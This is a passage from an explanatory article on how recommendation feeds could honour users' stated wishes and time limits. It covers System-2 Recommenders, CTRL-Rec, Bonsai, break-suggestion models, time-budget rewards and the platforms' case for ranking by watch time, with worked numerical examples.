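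Twitter's ranking had a much larger effect on use than on these ratings. Users whom Twitter had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a report on a workshop with staff from seven platforms. The two figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that people use a feed in proportion to how much they value it, although they come from different people and years, and small improvements in each tweet could add up.

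Ranking by stated wishes could show people more of what they already believe. The stated-preference feed was less hostile almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues avoided this problem in a variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without such hostility. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected by engagement ranking.

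Nobody scrolled through the new feed, so the study doesn't show whether people would have spent more or less time on it. A platform can't ask users about every video, but it can train a model to predict their answers and add the predictions to the score. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items, and one reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If both follow a bell curve, a model that accurate would put two random videos in the order the user prefers about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

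Even perfect predictions would not capture a wish to watch less. The lunchtime user might truthfully say that she wants to see each of a hundred kitchen videos, and still not want to watch all of them in one evening.

### Inferring benefit from return visits

Instead of asking users, a system could look at when they come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, a paper from Meta's research lab, start from the same split between an impulsive system 1 and a reflective system 2 as Kleinberg and colleagues. They assume that both bring people back to an app, but that the effect of impulse fades sooner. The rate at which a user visits at time t is

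λ(t) = μ + Σ [ a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s) ]

The sum covers all past sessions, and s is the time since each one. The base rate μ covers visits that no earlier session caused. For each session, a₁ measures how "moreish" it was (how strongly it appealed to impulse), and a₂ measures how useful it was. These two effects decay at rates β₁ and β₂ respectively, with β₁ larger than β₂.

Suppose one session is purely moreish and another purely useful, and each causes 0.4 extra visits on average. The table uses the decay rates from the researchers' tests, 4 and 1, with a day as the unit of time.

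| Time since the session | Extra visits per day after a moreish session | Extra visits per day after a useful session |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 12 hours | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 1 day | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| 2 days | 0.001 | 0.05 |

Both sessions eventually lead to the same number of visits, so counting visits alone can't distinguish them. The method instead uses the timing of the visits to estimate which videos make sessions useful to a given user, then ranks videos by usefulness alone.

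Agarwal and colleagues prove that enough data can separate the two effects if they decay at different rates and the content of a session does not depend on when earlier visits happened. A feed that learns from every visit would break the second condition. They tested the method only on data generated from their own model. In those tests, the method found the most useful videos, while ranking by both effects together lost almost half the usefulness when the two were even slightly opposed.

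The method assumes that impulsive use leaves no lasting trace. Allcott and colleagues' payments had a lasting effect, which gives reason to doubt this. If habits can last for weeks, the model would wrongly count habitual use as useful. The researchers say they don't model long-term addictive use. They point to other evidence that people tend to keep using services that benefit them, and they expect return visits to be, on average, a better guide to usefulness than engagement is.

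If a user wants to visit less and decides to open the app only once a day, the model may still estimate that her recent sessions were less useful and change her feed. It should put less pressure on her to return quickly than Kuaishou's RLUR does, because it ranks by estimated usefulness and not by how soon she will return. But a company could use the same model to maximise daily users, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that recommending moreish content might be one way to do it.

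### Instructions in ordinary language

A button press leaves the system to guess what the user objected to, whereas a sentence can say it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, add a typed request to the usual scoring formula. (Micah Carroll also led the work on penalising changes in users' tastes.) In the notation used earlier for scores,

score(u, v, r) = Σₖ wₖ · pₖ(u, v) + w_c · m(u, v, r)

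where r is the request, m predicts how well video v would satisfy it, and w_c is the weight on the request. In the first scoring example, the argument video beat the kitchen video by 22.0 to 19.8. If the user types "no more arguments", and m is 0 for the argument video and 1 for the kitchen video, any weight above 2.2 puts the kitchen video first.

A large language model could estimate m, but running it on every item for every request would take far too long. The researchers instead had one judge how well films fitted simulated requests, and trained two smaller networks on 220,000 of these judgements. The smaller networks produce embeddings for requests and films, as Meta's retrieval networks do for users and items. Each new request needs only one more embedding, so the method is fast enough to change which items the system retrieves as well as their order.

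Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, tried two versions of a film recommender for eight minutes each. Both versions had filters for genre and decade, and one also accepted typed requests. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control at 5.4 with typed requests and 4.4 without, and their satisfaction at 5.7 and 4.9. They marked 16% of the recommended films as interesting with typed requests and 14% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sample was too small to rule out a moderate effect on engagement in either direction. The study measured interest in films, which people choose one at a time, so it is weak evidence of how long someone would stay on a feed that plays automatically.

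The request had a weight of 0.995 in this study, so it almost entirely determined the result. Companies usually choose such weights by testing different versions on users. A company that picked the version with the most viewing might give the request too little weight to overcome a few extra seconds of expected watch time.

A request to spend less time raises a different problem, because the formula scores one video at a time. If a user types "help me stop after half an hour" and every video fits that request equally badly, m is the same for all of them, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the order unchanged. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the system could handle a request for no political content after 8 pm. But because a ranking always puts some video first, a request for no videos at all after 8 pm would need a separate rule to end the feed.

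*BONSAI* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) goes further and does not learn from the user's own behaviour. It was built for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders create feeds. The user describes the feed she wants, and a language model suggests sources and rules, which she can edit. A language model then scores each post from 0 to 10 against the rules and drops those that score 0. The user also chooses how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the final order.

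Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, used Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Fifteen of the feeds included instructions to reduce or remove something. Reviewers checked posts from 14 of the feeds and judged 70% relevant, while 7% were posts the user's instructions should have excluded. One participant was glad to be able to like a post without worrying that it would change the feed.

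The main drawback was the effort involved. Four participants worked hard on their feeds and thought it worthwhile, and five made few changes and were satisfied. The other six were dissatisfied with their first feed and either gave up on it or built another. One wanted more control but also wanted "to continue to be lazy". El Malki and colleagues warn of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that few people use while its main feed stays the same. They also expect that a large platform would need a cheaper method, such as the embeddings in CTRL-Rec, instead of running a language model on every post.

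Bonsai lets people control what they see, but not how long they spend on the feed. One participant said of the first feed, "This is the most interesting my feed has been in a while." A more interesting feed is the tool's purpose, but it also gives people a reason to keep scrolling. The study did not test whether total use rose or fell.

### More varied feeds

A platform can also change the mix of videos without asking anyone. This adds no information about a user's wishes, but it might make the feed easier to leave. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* tests the idea with a simulation. Its model estimates the value of watching a video as

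value = aC − ½bC² + wCT

Here C is the logarithm of the time spent on the current video, and T is a discounted sum of earlier viewing in the session. The researchers fitted a, b and w to viewing records. They defined a video's value as its predicted chance of a click plus the share of it that the user watched.

The "addiction degree", w, is positive if earlier viewing makes the next video more rewarding. The "addiction peak" is the amount of viewing at which value stops rising and fatigue sets in. It came after an average of 6.7 minutes in one dataset of short-video users and 4.9 minutes in another.

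The researchers then trained a language model to imitate users by predicting how long they would watch each video. They reordered the videos in real sessions with two algorithms that balance categories and move less popular videos up. The simulated peak fell from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and the addiction degree became negative, meaning that earlier viewing made the next video less rewarding.

Neither measure tracks session length, since people can keep watching long after the peak. The value in the formula also comes from clicks and viewing, so it has the usual weakness of revealed preference, which is that people's behaviour may not reflect what they want. The test is partly circular because the researchers used the same addiction model to train the simulated users and to score them. Real people might also tire sooner only because the reordered feed was worse.

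Kim and Lee's small experiment is consistent with this, since their students had shorter sessions when the videos were mixed. But variety can also extend a session. The simulation paper names similar content as a main cause of fatigue, and suggests that platforms could use its simulator to keep adults coming back without tiring them. A company could then add just enough variety to prevent boredom, so a user who had asked for less repetition would stay longer.

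### Learning when to suggest a break

Break reminders usually follow a timer that the user sets. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, propose that the system should learn when to suggest them, with the aim of maximising long-term engagement. In their model, good recommendations make a user ask for items more often, but each item uses up some of her interest, which recovers during breaks. If the system answers a share p of her requests with a break, the rate at which she makes requests settles at

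λ = (γ/δ) · 1/(1 − p) · (1 − (α/β)/(1 − p))

or at zero if the formula gives a negative number. The pull of the recommendations is β, and α is how fast her use declines without them. Her interest recovers at a rate γ, and δ measures how quickly viewing uses it up. The value of p that maximises requests is 1 − 2α/β, or zero if that is negative.

Suppose that γ/δ is 100 requests a week and α/β is 0.4.

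| Share of requests answered with a break | Requests per week | Videos shown per week |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 60 |
| 20% | 62.5 | 50 |
| 50% | 40 | 20 |

The system would offer breaks on 20% of requests, because that rate brings the most requests. The user would see fewer videos but turn to the app slightly more often. If she wanted to pick up her phone less, the system would have absorbed her wish. Breaks on half of her requests would have reduced both numbers, but the system wouldn't offer that many because it maximises requests. Someone whose α/β is 0.6 would get no breaks, even if she had asked for them, because the formula has no term for what she asks for.

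Saig and Rosenfeld tested the method on simulated users based on film ratings, and it increased interactions by 5.98% compared with a system that never suggested breaks. Although the test involved no real people, it shows that a company could adopt a wellbeing feature purely because it expects more use in the long run.

### A time budget in the objective

To act on a wish for less time, a company could penalise viewing past a daily limit that the user chooses, as in the earlier example of a two-point deduction, or simply stop rewarding it. Suppose the lunchtime user chooses 30 minutes. If t is her viewing for the day in minutes, the reward could be

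reward = min(t, 30) − c · max(t − 30, 0)

where c is the cost of each minute past the limit. Now suppose that she has watched for 28 minutes and the system has two videos to choose from. After a gripping one, there is a 20% chance that she stops at 30 minutes and an 80% chance that she goes on to 60. After a calmer one, the chances are 70% and 30%.

| Rule for minutes past the limit | Expected reward, gripping video | Expected reward, calmer video |
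|---|---|---|
| Each earns 1, as now | 54 | 39 |
| Each earns 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Each costs 1 | 6 | 21 |

Under the present rule, the system picks the gripping video. If extra minutes add nothing to the score, the two videos tie, and any other term in the objective decides between them. A slightly higher chance of a like would be enough for the system to pick the gripping video again. If extra minutes lower the score, helping her stop raises it.

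The ranking formula would have to change too. If the weight on each second became −1 after 30 minutes, the kitchen video in the first scoring example would score −16.2 and the argument video −32. A system that always shows the top video would then play the kitchen one and keep choosing whichever video it predicted she would watch for the shortest time. Ending the feed once no video scores above zero would be more honest.

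The system can still absorb a budget in other ways. Every minute up to 30 earns a point, so if she usually watches for 15, the system gains by getting her to use the whole allowance. It also gains if she raises her limit, and a system that plans over weeks might learn which videos people tend to see before raising theirs. Engineers could remove that incentive by using the old limit to calculate the reward for a month after any change. They would also have to count the whole day's viewing, because a limit that restarted with each session would reward the system for splitting an hour into two visits.

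*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated recommender with two parts. One part earned a point when a user accepted a recommendation and lost one when the user rejected it. The other earned a point when the user avoided content and lost one for prolonged use. With an ordinary engagement-maximising recommender, simulated users for whom most content was addictive mostly ended up overusing it. The two-part system reduced overuse, but many users eventually left altogether. When both parts learned from every interaction, more users settled into moderate use. The simulated users never stated a limit, because the researchers decided what counted as prolonged use. Real users may also behave differently.

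### What would replace watch time

The Commission's proposal to stop using viewing time as a signal would remove the most obvious reward for long sessions. In the first scoring example, the argument video would fall from 22.0 to −5 and the kitchen video from 19.8 to 1.8, so the kitchen video would rank first. The remaining terms would still favour longer sessions if the system added them up over time, because a user who likes one kitchen video in ten gives two likes in a session of 20 videos and four in a session of 40.

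The choice of substitute for watch time also matters. Completion rate is viewing time divided by length, so a rule that allowed it would restore much of the watch-time signal. It would also favour very short videos. If 90% of viewers finish a 12-second clip and 50% finish a one-minute repair guide, the clip ranks higher even if the guide is more useful to them. Comments and shares have a different weakness. Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had found that widely shared posts tended to be of lower quality. A rule based on comments and shares might also favour videos of car-park arguments, since people like to take sides. In 2021, Facebook stopped promoting political posts on the basis of predicted comments and shares.

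Removing predicted engagement from the ranking reduces use. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram moved some users to largely chronological feeds for three months, and their average time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. But the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. A feed of strangers' videos also has no obvious chronological version, because the newest uploads come from people the user has never chosen to follow.

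### The platforms' case for watch time

One reason platforms rely on watch time, even if they don't want people to overuse their apps, is that users give little explicit feedback. This makes it hard to learn someone's taste in thousands of topics, although Google's training on dislikes shows that a system can make good use of a few dislikes. The scarcity matters much less for a time limit, which a user has to state only once.

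Explicit feedback is also noisy, as the correlation of 0.2 suggests. This favours watch time only if watch time better predicts what people later say they wanted. Cunningham and colleagues report that few people use feed controls, but when people do, their choices agree well with surveys and measures of quality. They also report that changes in ranking rarely affect overall satisfaction enough for an ordinary experiment to detect. A company that honoured stated wishes might therefore struggle to prove that its users were happier.

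Manipulation is a weaker objection to using stated wishes, because people game engagement too. In 2019, Facebook found that administrators abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran many of the most popular pages for American religious and ethnic groups. They mainly copied posts that had already drawn high engagement. A survey of randomly chosen users is harder to game than likes or buttons, since nobody can volunteer to answer it. Outsiders would also gain little by manipulating a time limit that affects only one person's feed.

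The best evidence for watch time comes from YouTube, which in 2012 switched from maximising clicks alone to maximising a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but more people kept coming back in the long run. Watch time helped because a misleading thumbnail can get people to click but not to stay. However, this only shows an improvement over using clicks alone, and people don't click to start videos in a feed that plays them automatically. Creators can instead exploit watch time by promising a surprise at the end of a video.

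YouTube later lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. Facebook ran the opposite test by removing some of its quality measures for a group of users. Their activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. Companies usually test a change for only one or two weeks before launching it, so they could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion from either test.

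In both cases, better content increased use over time. Cunningham and colleagues likewise conclude that asking people what they want to see can raise retention. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to act on requests about topics. A time budget would make commercial sense only if it kept enough people from quitting to make up for the minutes that everyone else stopped watching.
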